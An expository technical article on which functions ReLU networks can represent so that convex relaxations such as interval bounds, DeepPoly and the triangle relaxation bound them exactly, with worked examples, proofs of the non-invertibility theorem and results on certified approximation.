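# Which functions ReLU networks can represent so that convex relaxations bound them exactly

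## What it means for a relaxation to be exact

Neural network verification means trying to prove statements about a trained network's output over a whole region of inputs. A typical region is a photograph and all images that differ from it only slightly in each pixel, and a typical statement is that the network gives them all the same label. Deciding exactly whether such a statement is true takes a lot of computation, so many verifiers use a convex relaxation. They replace the graph of the network, the set of all its input-output pairs, with a larger convex set that is easier to compute with, and use that set to bound the output.

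These bounds are safe but often loose. The looseness depends on both the relaxation and the network, because many networks compute the same function and a relaxation can return different bounds for each of them. We can therefore ask, for a given function and relaxation, whether some network computes the function in a form that the relaxation bounds exactly. Researchers have answered this question one relaxation at a time, often by working out one small function in full.

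### ReLU networks and the functions they compute

A ReLU network alternates affine layers, which map a vector v to Wv + b for some matrix W and vector b, with ReLU layers, which apply the rectified linear unit ReLU(x) = max(x, 0) to every coordinate. Each coordinate of a ReLU layer is a neuron. It outputs 0 when its input is negative and otherwise outputs the input unchanged.

Every ReLU network computes a piecewise-linear function, which here always means a continuous function made of finitely many affine pieces. Each input determines a pattern of which neurons receive negative inputs. On the inputs that share a pattern, the network is a composition of affine maps, so it is affine. There are finitely many patterns, and the function is continuous because ReLU is. Conversely, Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* that every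 piecewise-linear function of n variables is computed by some ReLU network with at most ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ hidden layers. For a function of one variable with p pieces, one hidden layer with at most p neurons is enough.

The class of functions is simple to describe. It includes |x|, which is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and max(x, y), which is y + ReLU(x − y). Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, say that a network encodes a function if the two agree on every input in the domain. By this definition, each function has infinitely many encodings. For instance, ReLU(x) equals x + ReLU(−x), because the second term is zero for positive x and the two terms cancel for negative x. Adding ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) to any network also leaves its output unchanged.

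### Bounding an output over a region

A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. To show that it labels everything in a region X as a cat, we must show that the cat score minus each other class's score stays positive throughout X. Each difference is an affine function of the scores, so we can fold it into the last layer and treat it as the single output f(x) of a slightly altered network. The problem is then to find the minimum (or the maximum) of f(x) over X. Usually X is a box, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each input coordinate. For example, "every pixel may change by at most ε" describes a box.

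One way to test robustness is to search the region for misclassified inputs. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, follows the gradient towards a misclassification while staying inside the region. Such a search can refute a claim of robustness but can't prove one. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with an image of an eight. PGD, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, found no image that the network misclassified, but an exhaustive search found one, within the same permitted change, that the network classified as a two.

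To prove that f is positive on a region, a verifier needs a sound lower bound, meaning a number L such that f(x) ≥ L for every x in the region. A positive L completes the proof, but a negative L is inconclusive because f may dip below zero or L may just be loose. A convex relaxation always gives sound bounds because its convex set contains every true input-output pair, and minimizing over a larger set can't raise the minimum. A loose relaxation may therefore fail to prove that f is positive when it is, but it never leads to a false proof.

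Complete verifiers return exact bounds for every network, but in the worst case they work through all the on-off patterns of the neurons, and the problem they solve is NP-complete. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, noted that Reluplex, an early complete verifier, could take several hours on a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons. Their relaxation, CROWN, took about a minute on one processor core for a network of over 10,000 neurons. Complete verifiers have since improved a good deal, largely by splitting the problem into parts and bounding each part with a relaxation, so the quality of the relaxation matters for them too.

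### Relaxations that treat each neuron alone

Suppose a neuron y = ReLU(v) has an input v between l and u. If u ≤ 0, then y = 0, and if l ≥ 0, then y = v. In both cases the neuron is called stable, and its graph is a line segment, which is already convex. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and its graph is not convex because it has a kink at the origin. Relaxations differ in the convex region they put around this kinked graph.

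Interval bounds, or IBP for interval bound propagation, keep only a lower and an upper number for each neuron:

ReLU(l) ≤ y ≤ ReLU(u), which for an unstable neuron means 0 ≤ y ≤ u.

These bounds don't relate y to v, so the region they allow in the (v, y)-plane is a rectangle. The same method bounds affine layers. If the inputs have midpoints m and half-widths r, then the outputs have midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is the entrywise absolute value of W. Gowal and colleagues point out that the whole computation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

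DeepPoly, which is mathematically the same as CROWN, keeps one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound per neuron:

λv ≤ y ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

The upper line is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u). Any lower slope λ between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, and practical verifiers usually pick 0 or 1 for each neuron depending on l and u. For theoretical purposes, Baader and colleagues fix λ at 0 or 1 for every neuron, which gives two relaxations, DeepPoly-0 and DeepPoly-1. To bound the output from above, the verifier writes it as a linear combination of the last layer's neurons and replaces each neuron by its upper line where the coefficient is positive and by its lower line where the coefficient is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the input x is left. It then maximises the resulting linear function over the input box by picking the better end of the range for each coordinate.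 Unlike interval bounds, this procedure tracks how neurons depend on the input, and it loses no precision on affine layers.

The triangle relaxation uses both lower lines at once:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

The region is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). All three corners lie on the graph of the ReLU, so any convex set that contains the graph contains the triangle. The triangle is therefore the convex hull of the graph, the smallest convex set containing it. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) states this as a proposition. Given only l and u, a convex relaxation that treats each ReLU alone can't be tighter. With the triangle, the verifier has to solve a linear program over all the constraints together instead of substituting lines.

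For l = −1 and u = 1, the rectangle has area 2, the DeepPoly region has area 1 with either slope, and the triangle has area 1/2. A smaller region does not always give tighter output bounds, though. The true range of ReLU(v) on [−1, 1] is [0, 1]. Interval bounds return exactly this range, but DeepPoly-1 returns [−1, 1] because its only lower bound is y ≥ v. From here on, a relaxation is exact if it gives the correct minimum and maximum of the output, even if its region around the graph is much larger than necessary.

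All of these relaxations need l and u for every hidden neuron, but only the first layer's bounds come directly from the input box. For deeper neurons, the verifier also has to compute l and u with a relaxation, so a loose bound early in the network widens the regions for every later layer.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, spent more than 22 CPU-years solving the triangle relaxation to optimality on trained image classifiers. On digit-recognition networks without certified training, the largest perturbation they could prove safe was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the size at which PGD found a misclassified input. They called this the convex relaxation barrier because no better solver for single-neuron relaxations can get past it.

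### Relaxations that tie neurons together

Multi-neuron relaxations add constraints that involve several neurons at once. An early example, k-ReLU, jointly constrains the inputs and outputs of at most k unstable neurons in one layer. It can be added to any verifier that works with bounds on the neurons' inputs (*A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, 2021).

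A multi-neuron relaxation can always be tightened by using larger groups of neurons or more layers, so experiments can't show what the whole family is unable to do. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) avoids this problem by defining idealised relaxations at the tightest end of the family.

P1 is the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation. For each layer, it starts from the set of inputs that the earlier constraints allow, forms the graph of the entire layer over that set, and takes the convex hull of the graph. (Affine and ReLU layers count separately here, and affine layers again lose nothing.) P1 is impractical for large networks, but it is useful in impossibility proofs because if P1 can't bound a network exactly, no practical layerwise relaxation can. For ReLU networks, the "optimal layer-wise convex relaxation"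 of Salman and colleagues is the triangle, which is much weaker than P1.

Pr does the same for r consecutive layers jointly. If r is the number of layers in the network, the relaxation is the convex hull of the whole network's graph. Its bounds are then exact, because a set and its convex hull have the same minimum and maximum in each coordinate. But Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* that producing the tightest relaxation of an entire network is no easier than the original verification problem.

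M1 is one of the weaker multi-neuron relaxations. In each ReLU layer, it takes the convex hull of one neuron's output together with all of the layer's inputs, and uses the triangle for every other neuron. The triangle uses only the interval [l, u] of the neuron's own input. M1 gains precision by also using what the verifier has established about how the layer's inputs depend on one another. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues use a similar method, which they describe as a tightened single-neuron relaxation. Here it counts as multi-neuron because its constraints involve more than one coordinate of the layer's input.

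### A network that always outputs zero

Mao and colleagues illustrate these definitions with the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on the interval [−1, 1]. Its output is always 0. The first affine layer copies the input into a = x and b = x, the ReLU layer computes c = ReLU(a) and d = ReLU(b), and the last layer outputs f = c − d.

Interval bounds give a and b the range [−1, 1], and hence c and d the range [0, 1]. The interval for f has midpoint 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 and half-width 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so it is [−1, 1]. The upper end corresponds to c = 1 and d = 0, which no input produces. Interval bounds include this pair because they treat c and d as independent, although both depend on x.

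DeepPoly does keep such a record. For the upper bound on f, it replaces c by its upper line (x + 1)/2 and d by its lower line λx, which leaves

f ≤ (x + 1)/2 − λx.

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 1 at x = 1 when λ = 0 and at x = −1 when λ = 1. DeepPoly-0 and DeepPoly-1 therefore both return [−1, 1], no better than interval bounds. Setting λ = 1/2 would cancel the x terms and give f ≤ 1/2.

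Under the triangle relaxation, d must satisfy d ≥ 0 and d ≥ x, so the upper bound on f is the largest value of (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x), which is 1/2, at x = 0. By symmetry, the lower bound is −1/2. These bounds are not exact because the triangle allows c and d to vary independently. At x = 0, each can take any value from 0 to 1/2, so the point c = 1/2, d = 0 satisfies every constraint.

M1 leaves the bounds at [−1/2, 1/2]. It relates c to both a and b, but a and b are equal, so this adds nothing to the triangle for c, and d still gets its own triangle.

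P1 takes the convex hull of all reachable combinations (a, b, c, d). Every combination satisfies c = d, and because this equation is linear, every point of the convex hull satisfies it too, so f = c − d is exactly 0. A relaxation that considers the two neurons jointly is enough to get this result.

Now take a different network for the same function, one whose weights and biases are all zero. Every relaxation returns [0, 0] for it.

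| Relaxation on [−1, 1] | Bounds for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) | Bounds for the network "0" |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | [−1, 1] | [0, 0] |
| DeepPoly-0, DeepPoly-1 | [−1, 1] | [0, 0] |
| Triangle | [−1/2, 1/2] | [0, 0] |
| M1 | [−1/2, 1/2] | [0, 0] |
| P1 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |

### Completeness and expressivity

Concluding from the middle column of this table that the triangle relaxation can't handle the zero function would mix up two properties.

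A relaxation is complete if it returns exact bounds for every network. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) shows that the triangle relaxation is not complete. The relaxation's error also has no upper limit, because the output can be scaled up. Multiplying it by 1,000 leaves the function at zero but widens the triangle bounds to [−500, 500].

Baader and colleagues say that a set of networks can express a class of functions precisely under a relaxation if, for each function in the class, the set contains a network that encodes the function and that the relaxation bounds exactly. The zero function meets this condition under every relaxation in the table, because each one bounds the network "0" exactly. Loose bounds on ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which also encodes the zero function, are therefore not evidence against expressivity.

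Completeness requires a relaxation to be exact for every network, while expressivity requires only that for every function there is some network computing it for which the relaxation is exact. A single network with inexact bounds therefore refutes completeness, and a single network with exact bounds is enough to show that a relaxation can handle a given function. Showing that a relaxation can't handle a function requires ruling out all of the infinitely many networks that compute it, of any width and depth, as Baader and colleagues did for the maximum of two numbers under the triangle relaxation. The experiments of Salman and colleagues concern completeness, since they measured how loose the bounds were on particular trained networks. They leave open whether other networks computing the same functions would have tighter bounds.

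Someone verifying an existing network cares about completeness, or at least about how loose the bounds are on that network. Someone about to train a network has some choice over the result, so they care about expressivity, which is whether any network that represents the desired function can be bounded exactly.

### Exact on every box, exact on one region

"The relaxation bounds the network exactly" still leaves open over which inputs. The two main theoretical papers fill this in differently.

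Baader and colleagues call a relaxation precise for a network h that encodes f if, for every box B inside the domain, the relaxation returns exactly the interval [min f, max f] over B. The same network has to work for all boxes.

Mao and colleagues fix a region X, which can be any convex polytope (a bounded region with flat sides, such as a box). They then ask for a network g that equals f on X and for which the relaxation gives the true minimum and maximum of f over X. The network g may depend on X. They require nothing of g outside X, or of its bounds on smaller regions inside X.

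Under the triangle relaxation, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is exact on the region [1, 2] but not on every box in [−1, 2]. On [1, 2] both neurons are stable, the relaxation uses c = x and d = x, and the bounds are exactly [0, 0]. On a box [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the same calculation as before gives an upper bound of −lu/(u − l) and a lower bound of lu/(u − l). The upper bound is 1/2 on [−1, 1], as in the table, and 0.005 on [−0.01, 0.01]. The error shrinks with the box but stays above zero as long as 0 is in the box's interior.

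An encoding can therefore be exact on one box without being exact on every box.

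## The clamp and the absolute value under interval bounds

Interval bounds keep little information about a network, but they can still be exact for some functions. One is the clamp to [0, 1], which raises negative numbers to 0, lowers numbers above 1 to 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. It has an encoding that interval bounds handle exactly on every box. The absolute value has no such encoding, although it too is a function of one variable with only a few pieces. The difference is that the clamp never decreases, while the absolute value decreases and then increases.

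### Two encodings of the clamp

The obvious way to write the clamp is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). On the box [−1, 2], interval bounds give ReLU(x) the range [0, 2] and ReLU(x − 1) the range [0, 1]. Subtracting these ranges gives output bounds of [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2], although the clamp's values always lie in [0, 1]. As with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the upper bound comes from a pair of neuron values, here 2 and 0, that no input produces.

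Interval bounds on the clamp can be loose even when both neurons are stable. On the box [2, 3], for example, the clamp is constantly 1, but interval bounds give [2, 3] − [1, 2] = [0, 2].

A nested encoding does better:

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

The inner ReLU sets negative inputs to 0, and the outer ReLU, together with the two subtractions, caps the output at 1. On [−1, 2] the inner ReLU has the range [0, 2], so 1 − ReLU(x) has the range [−1, 1]. The outer ReLU turns this into [0, 1], and subtracting from 1 gives [0, 1], which is the exact range of the clamp.

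Nesting gives exact interval bounds on any box because each step is a continuous monotone function of a single number. Such a function maps an interval onto the interval between the images of its endpoints, and interval bounds compute exactly those images at every step. The difference encoding instead uses x twice, and interval bounds treat the two copies as independent.

The second hidden layer is necessary. Suppose a network with one hidden layer computed the clamp and had exact interval bounds on [−1, 2]. Its output is a constant plus a sum of terms M·ReLU(Nx + b), and the width of its interval bounds is the sum of the widths of the terms' ranges. Exact bounds have width 1, and the clamp rises by 1 from −1 to 2, so no term can decrease. Since the clamp is flat on [−1, 0] and on [1, 2], every term must be flat there too. But each term has at most one kink, so it can't be flat, rise and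 then be flat again, which means that every term, and therefore the network, would be constant on [−1, 2].

### Every monotone function of one variable

Baader and colleagues use a scaled and shifted version of the nested clamp as a building block. For x₀ < x₁ and a height β ≥ 0, the step

φ(x) = β − ReLU(β − (β/(x₁ − x₀))·ReLU(x − x₀))

is 0 up to x₀, rises in a straight line to β at x₁ and stays there. With x₀ = 0, x₁ = 1 and β = 1 it is the clamp itself. On any box [l, u] its interval bounds are [φ(l), φ(u)], for the same reason as before.

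Now take any piecewise-linear function f that never decreases, with breakpoints x₀ < x₁ < … < xₙ at the ends of its pieces. Give each piece a step φᵢ that rises from 0 to f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ₋₁) between xᵢ₋₁ and xᵢ. Then

f(x) = f(x₀) + φ₁(x) + φ₂(x) + … + φₙ(x),

because at any x the steps to the left are complete, the steps to the right have not started, and the step in between follows the slope of f. For a function that never increases, we can encode −f and flip the sign at the end.

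This sum uses x many times. That reuse made the interval bounds loose for the difference encoding of the clamp, but it doesn't here, because every step is smallest at l and largest at u. Adding the intervals [φᵢ(l), φᵢ(u)] to f(x₀) therefore gives exactly [f(l), f(u)], the true range of f on the box. Reusing an input loosens the bounds only when some terms rise while others fall.

For example, let f rise from 0 to 2 on [0, 1], stay at 2 until x = 2 and then rise to 3 at x = 3. The flat piece needs no step, so f is the sum of a step of height 2 on [0, 1] and a step of height 1 on [2, 3]. On the box [0.5, 2.5], the two steps have ranges [1, 2] and [0, 0.5], which add up to [1, 2.5], the exact range of f. The usual encoding with one hidden layer, 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2), gives the bounds [−2, 5.5] on the same box.

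The price of exactness is modest: two hidden layers, and two neurons for each piece that isn't flat.

### The absolute value

The absolute value is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On [−1, 1] each neuron has the range [0, 1], so interval bounds return [0, 2], although |x| is at most 1. On a box [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the upper bound is u − l instead of the larger of u and −l. The excess is the distance from 0 to the nearer end of the box. It arises because interval bounds allow both terms to be large at once, although at most one is nonzero for any x.

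We could try to repair this with the trick that worked for the clamp, and cap the output at 1:

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)).

This network still computes |x| on [−1, 1], and its interval bounds there are exactly [0, 1], which is enough if we need exactness only on that box. On [−1/2, 1/2], interval arithmetic bounds each of the two ReLUs by [0, 1/2] and their sum by [0, 1], so the cap at 1 has no effect. The true range is [0, 1/2]. Lowering the cap to 1/2 would make the bounds exact on the smaller box, but the network would then no longer compute |x| on [−1, 1].

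Using more layers, or several caps that switch on in different places, does not make the network exact on every box either. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved a theorem that rules out all such networks in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*.

### The non-invertibility theorem

For a bounded set N of points, the hull H∞(N) is the smallest box that contains N. In each coordinate, it runs from the smallest value in N to the largest. The hull of {−1, 1} is the interval [−1, 1], and the hull of {(0, 1), (1, 0)} is the unit square.

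A box M lies strictly inside H∞(N), written M ⊏ H∞(N), if it avoids both ends of the hull in every coordinate where the hull has positive width. Where the hull has zero width, M must have the same single value, so a single point counts as strictly inside its own hull. Mirman and colleagues need this convention because a neuron may be constant on N, for example because it is switched off, and the hull of the neurons' values then has no interior in the ordinary sense.

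Finally, write f#(B) for the interval bounds that a network f gets on a box B.

**Theorem.** Let f be a ReLU network of any architecture, and let N be a non-empty, closed and bounded set of inputs that f maps to the same output y. Then there is a box M ⊏ H∞(N) with y ∈ f#(M).

In plain words, if several inputs share an output, then the interval bounds on some box strictly between those inputs already contain that output.

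For the absolute value, take any t > 0 in the domain. Since −t and t both have output t, every network that computes |x| has a box [a, b] with −t < a ≤ b < t whose interval bounds contain t. The true maximum of |x| on [a, b] is the larger of −a and b, which is less than t, so the upper bound is too high. For the capped network and t = 1, [−1/2, 1/2] is such a box. Since t can be arbitrarily small, every network that computes |x| has boxes with inexact bounds arbitrarily close to 0.

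Mirman, Baader and Vechev, in *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (2022), the journal version of the work, condense this to the claim that no network for a non-invertible function has precise interval bounds everywhere. Taken literally, that is too broad, because the clamp is non-invertible (it maps every negative number to 0) and its nested encoding is exact on every box. Applied to the clamp with N = {−1, 0}, the theorem gives a box between −1 and 0 whose bounds contain 0. This is not an error, because the clamp equals 0 on the whole box. The theorem implies an error only if the function takes a different value somewhere between the two points.

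A piecewise-linear function of one variable has an encoding with exact interval bounds on every box if and only if it is monotone. The step construction gives such an encoding for every monotone function. A function that is not monotone has a hill or a valley. For a hill, let c be a height a little below the top, and let a < b be the points on either side where the function passes through c, so that it stays above c between them. By the theorem, for any encoding, some box strictly inside [a, b] has interval bounds that contain c. The function's values on that box are all above c, so the bounds are not exact. The same argument works upside down for a valley.

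With two variables, monotonicity no longer guarantees that interval bounds can be exact. The function max(x, y) is nondecreasing in both inputs and equals 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The smallest box containing both points is the unit square, so some box strictly inside the square has interval bounds that contain 1, although max(x, y) is below 1 throughout the interior. The sum x + y avoids this problem because it also equals 1 at points inside the square.

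### Why the theorem holds

Mirman and colleagues prove the theorem by induction on how the network is built. They assemble every ReLU network from a few operations: output a constant, multiply by a non-zero constant, apply ReLU, add two numbers, duplicate a value (x becomes (x, x)), run two networks side by side on separate inputs, and feed the output of one network into another. Breaking a network up this way does not change its interval bounds.

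When the input is a box, duplication is the only elementary operation whose outputs interval bounds do not capture exactly. It maps [l, u] to the diagonal of the square [l, u] × [l, u], but interval bounds keep the whole square, which is the smallest box containing that diagonal.

For a network that consists of one elementary operation, we can find the box M directly:

- If the operation is a duplication or a multiplication, only one input produces y. N is then a single point, and M = N will do.
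- A constant gives y everywhere, so M can be the centre of the hull.
- For ReLU with y > 0, there is again only one input. With y = 0, every point of N is at most 0, so the centre of the hull is too, and ReLU maps it to 0.
- For addition, N consists of pairs (s, y − s). The centre of the hull is another such pair, because averaging the smallest and largest s also averages their partners. Its sum is y, so M can be this one point.

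For two networks side by side, we apply the theorem to each and take the product of the two boxes.

The remaining case is a composition, where f first applies a network h and then a network g. All of h(N) goes to y under g. By the induction hypothesis for g, there is a box M′ ⊏ H∞(h(N)) with y ∈ g#(M′). But M′ is a box of intermediate values, and we need a box of inputs. Mirman and colleagues get it from a lemma that lets them pull boxes backwards through a network:

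If X is non-empty, closed and bounded, and Y is a box with Y ⊏ H∞(h(X)), then there is a box X′ ⊏ H∞(X) with Y ⊆ h#(X′).

With X = N and Y = M′, the lemma gives a box M ⊏ H∞(N) whose interval bounds under h cover M′. Enlarging an input box never shrinks its interval bounds, so y ∈ g#(M′) ⊆ g#(h#(M)) = f#(M), which completes the induction.

We prove the lemma by induction over the same operations. For a composition, we pull Y back through the later network and then through the earlier one. For a duplication, Y has two sides, Y₁ and Y₂, both strictly inside the hull of X, and X′ is the smallest box that contains both. This step introduces the error, since X′ may be much larger than either side. For multiplication by a constant, we divide Y by the constant. For ReLU, we take X′ = Y if X contains a positive number, because ReLU leaves positive values unchanged. Otherwise the output is always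 0, and we take X′ to be the centre of the hull of X. For an addition whose outputs on X differ, Y is strictly inside the range of sums that the hull of X allows, so we can shrink the hull's two sides in the same proportion until their sums are exactly Y. If all the sums on X are equal, we use the centre again.

For example, take ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with N = {−1, 1} and y = 1. The ReLU layer maps the two inputs to (0, 1) and (1, 0). The last operation is an addition, so we take the centre of their hull, (1/2, 1/2), whose sum is 1. No input produces this pair, because one of the two neurons is always 0. When we pull the pair back, ReLU leaves both halves unchanged, and undoing the multiplication by −1 turns the second into −1/2. Both values must come from the same interval for x, before it is duplicated, and the smallest interval containing them is [−1/2, 1/2]. Its interval bounds are [0, 1/2]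 + [0, 1/2] = [0, 1], which contain 1, as the theorem requires.

The theorem gives no lower limit on the size of the error, and there can't be a general one. Vechev, Mirman and Baader proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that a network can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, with interval bounds on each box that are equally close to the function's range there.

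### Three labelled points

Mirman and colleagues apply the theorem to classification. They take the points −2, 0 and 2 on a line, with labels −1, +1 and −1. A network classifies a point correctly if its output has the sign of the label. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so we can require each label to hold within any distance below 1 of its point without conflict.

One hidden layer is enough for a network that is truly robust in this sense. For any finite set of labelled points on a line, Mirman and colleagues construct such a network by adding up tent-shaped functions, one on each point, upright or upside down depending on the label. For the three points, the result is 1 − |x| on [−2, 2], which is positive exactly between −1 and 1.

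They then prove that no ReLU network can be proven robust by interval bounds at all three points for every radius below 1. If the output is positive on (−1, 1) and negative just outside, then by continuity it is 0 at −1 and 1. By the non-invertibility theorem, there is a box strictly inside [−1, 1] whose interval bounds contain 0. Some neighbourhood of 0 with radius below 1 contains this box, so the neighbourhood's bounds also contain 0 and don't prove that the output is positive there.

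The order of the quantifiers matters a lot here. For every network there is a radius below 1 at which the proof fails, but that radius depends on the network. There is no single radius below 1 that defeats all networks. To see this, fix a radius α < 1 and use two steps of height 1. Let S₁ rise between −2 + α and −α, let S₂ rise between α and 2 − α, and take

f(x) = −1 + 2·S₁(x) − 2·S₂(x).

This network has four neurons. Within distance α of any of the three points both steps are flat, so interval bounds return exactly −1, 1 and −1 and prove all three labels. With α = 0.99, the network is robust at every radius below 1, and interval bounds prove this at every radius below 0.995. From radius 0.995 on, they fail for the middle point. Moving α closer to 1 increases the radius at which they fail, but it also makes the network steeper, with slope 1/(1 − α), which is 100 for α = 0.99.

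So the result concerns provability all the way up to the boundary between the classes, which weakens one conclusion that Mirman and colleagues draw from it. They present their theorems as an explanation for why the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, was about 60% at the time, while ordinary accuracy was more than 95%. But such benchmarks test a fixed radius. If images of different classes are further apart than twice that radius, the three-point argument doesn't apply, and a network with provable labels at that radius exists. The theorem doesn't establish whether training can find such a network at a reasonable size.

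### Networks with one hidden layer

Mirman and colleagues give a result for networks with a single hidden layer and a radius α fixed in advance. They place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels −1, +1, −1, …, and call each labelled point a flip. They require the network's output to equal the label at each point, and interval bounds to prove the right sign within radius α of each point.

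For every α in (0, 1], no ReLU network with one hidden layer, however wide, achieves this for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more flips. This threshold is 9 points at α = 1/2 and 25 at α = 1/10, so the dataset depends on the radius.

The proof tracks how weight builds up towards the ends of the row of points. In a shortened version, the output is a constant plus terms M·ReLU(Nx + b). At a point c labelled −1, let A(c) be the sum of |MN| over the terms with M > 0 that are active at c. On the neighbourhood of radius α, the interval upper bound on each of these terms is α|MN| above its value at c, and the upper bound on every other term is at least its value at c. The upper bound on the output is therefore at least −1 + α·A(c). Once A(c) reaches 1/α, this bound is no longer negative, so interval bounds no longer prove the label.

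It remains to show that A(c) is large somewhere. Around each −1 that has a +1 on both sides, the output falls by 2 over a distance of 2 and then climbs back, so its slope must go from −1 or less to 1 or more. Only terms with M > 0 can increase the slope as x moves to the right. If m points have the label −1, the combined slope of these terms must therefore grow by at least 2(m − 2) between the leftmost and rightmost of those points. This combined slope is at least −A at the leftmost point and at most A at the rightmost, so A is at least m − 2 at one of the two. With enough label flips, m − 2 exceeds 1/α.

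The theorem depends on the requirement that the outputs be exactly ±1. Suppose instead that only the sign has to be right, as in the three-point result. With α = 1/4, the output can be (−3)ⁱ throughout the neighbourhood of the i-th point, with straight lines in between. We can build this function from neurons that all switch on as x increases. The slopes still accumulate towards the right, but the outputs grow just as fast. At the third point, the output is −27 and the interval bounds are [−43, −11]. In general, the half-width of the bounds stays below two thirds of the output's absolute value, so interval bounds prove every label for any number of flips. One hidden layer is therefore enough for the 13 flips that the theorem excludes at this radius when the outputs must be ±1, though the output at the thirteenth point is −1,594,323.

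The theorem therefore limits how well such networks can match a bounded function that goes up and down many times. The limit still holds when small errors in the outputs are allowed, because they barely change the slopes and the pile-up. *Expressivity of Certified Neural Networks*, a 2024 doctoral thesis from ETH Zurich, states that under interval bounds, ReLU networks with one hidden layer are not universal approximators, meaning that they can't approximate every continuous function as closely as one likes.

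A second hidden layer removes the obstacle, as it did for the clamp. We put one step in each gap between neighbouring points and alternately add and subtract the steps, as in the four-neuron network above. This gives outputs of exactly ±1 with exact interval bounds around every point, for any number of flips and any radius below 1.

### Other activation functions

Mirman and colleagues remark that their theorems extend to any monotone bounded activation function but not to non-monotone ones, such as |v|. A single neuron that computes |v| directly represents the absolute value without error, because interval bounds can return its exact range on any interval. In their preliminary experiments, though, replacing ReLU with non-monotone activations made networks no easier to train or verify.

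Changing the neuron can still help in theory. The appliedAI research summary *Boosting certified robustness of l infinity distance nets* discusses the limit of interval bounds alongside a result about networks whose neurons measure the distance from the input to a stored point w, which is |x − w| for one variable. If the data are suitably separated, a shallow network of this kind with as many neurons as training examples reaches 100% robust accuracy on those examples.

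## Approximating any continuous function under interval bounds

No ReLU network that computes |x| has exact interval bounds on every box, but a ReLU network can approximate |x| with interval bounds as close to exact as we like. Vechev and colleagues proved that such networks exist for every continuous function.

**Theorem.** Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and let δ > 0. Then there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B inside the set,

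[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B, and n#(B) again stands for the interval bounds of n on B.

The same network works for all boxes, including those that consist of a single point x, where both interval bounds equal n(x). The theorem therefore implies that n(x) is within δ of f(x), which is the classical universal approximation theorem. The new guarantee is stronger, because a network can represent a function exactly and still have loose interval bounds. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x| everywhere, but its interval upper bound on [−1, 1] is 2 instead of 1.

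Only the right-hand inclusion needs its own proof, because the left-hand one follows from it. Applying the right-hand inclusion to single points shows that n is within δ of f everywhere. The output of n is therefore at most l + δ at the point of B where f is smallest, and at least u − δ where f is largest. Interval bounds are sound, so they contain both outputs and everything between them, including [l + δ, u − δ].

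The bounds are sound for n, which only approximates f. Values of f may fall outside them by up to δ, so we have to widen them by δ at each end to get guaranteed bounds on f.

### Slicing the absolute value

Interval bounds on the capped network 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) are exact on [−1, 1] but can be loose on smaller boxes, because the right cap depends on the box. We can get around this by dividing the range of |x| into thin horizontal slices and giving each slice its own cap.

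Take slices of height 1/4. For k = 0, 1, 2, 3, let

cₖ(x) = 1/4 − ReLU(1/4 − ReLU(x − k/4) − ReLU(−x − k/4)).

For k = 0, 1, 2, 3, the function cₖ is the part of |x| between the heights k/4 and (k + 1)/4. It is 0 if |x| is below this range, 1/4 if |x| is above it, and |x| − k/4 if |x| is inside it. On [−1, 1], the sum c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + c₃ is therefore exactly |x|. The network has 12 neurons in two hidden layers.

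On the box [−3/8, 3/8], the two inner ReLUs of c₀ are each at most 3/8, and the cap limits their contribution to the correct value of 1/4. The inner ReLUs of c₁ are each at most 1/8. Interval bounds add these to get 1/4, although only one of the two ReLUs can be positive at a time. The other two slices contribute 0, so the upper bound is 1/2 instead of the correct 3/8.

| Box | True range of \|x\| | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | Four slices |
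|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | [0, 1] |
| [−5/8, 7/8] | [0, 7/8] | [0, 3/2] | [0, 7/8] |
| [−1/2, 1/2] | [0, 1/2] | [0, 1] | [0, 1/2] |
| [−3/8, 3/8] | [0, 3/8] | [0, 3/4] | [0, 1/2] |

At most one slice can have a wrong bound, because an error occurs only if both ends of the box lie inside the same slice. If the box extends past a slice on either side of 0, the cap gives the right value, and if the box doesn't reach the slice, the slice contributes 0. When an error occurs, the excess is at most half the height of the slice, here 1/8, however wide the box is. With the usual encoding, the excess grows with the width of the box.

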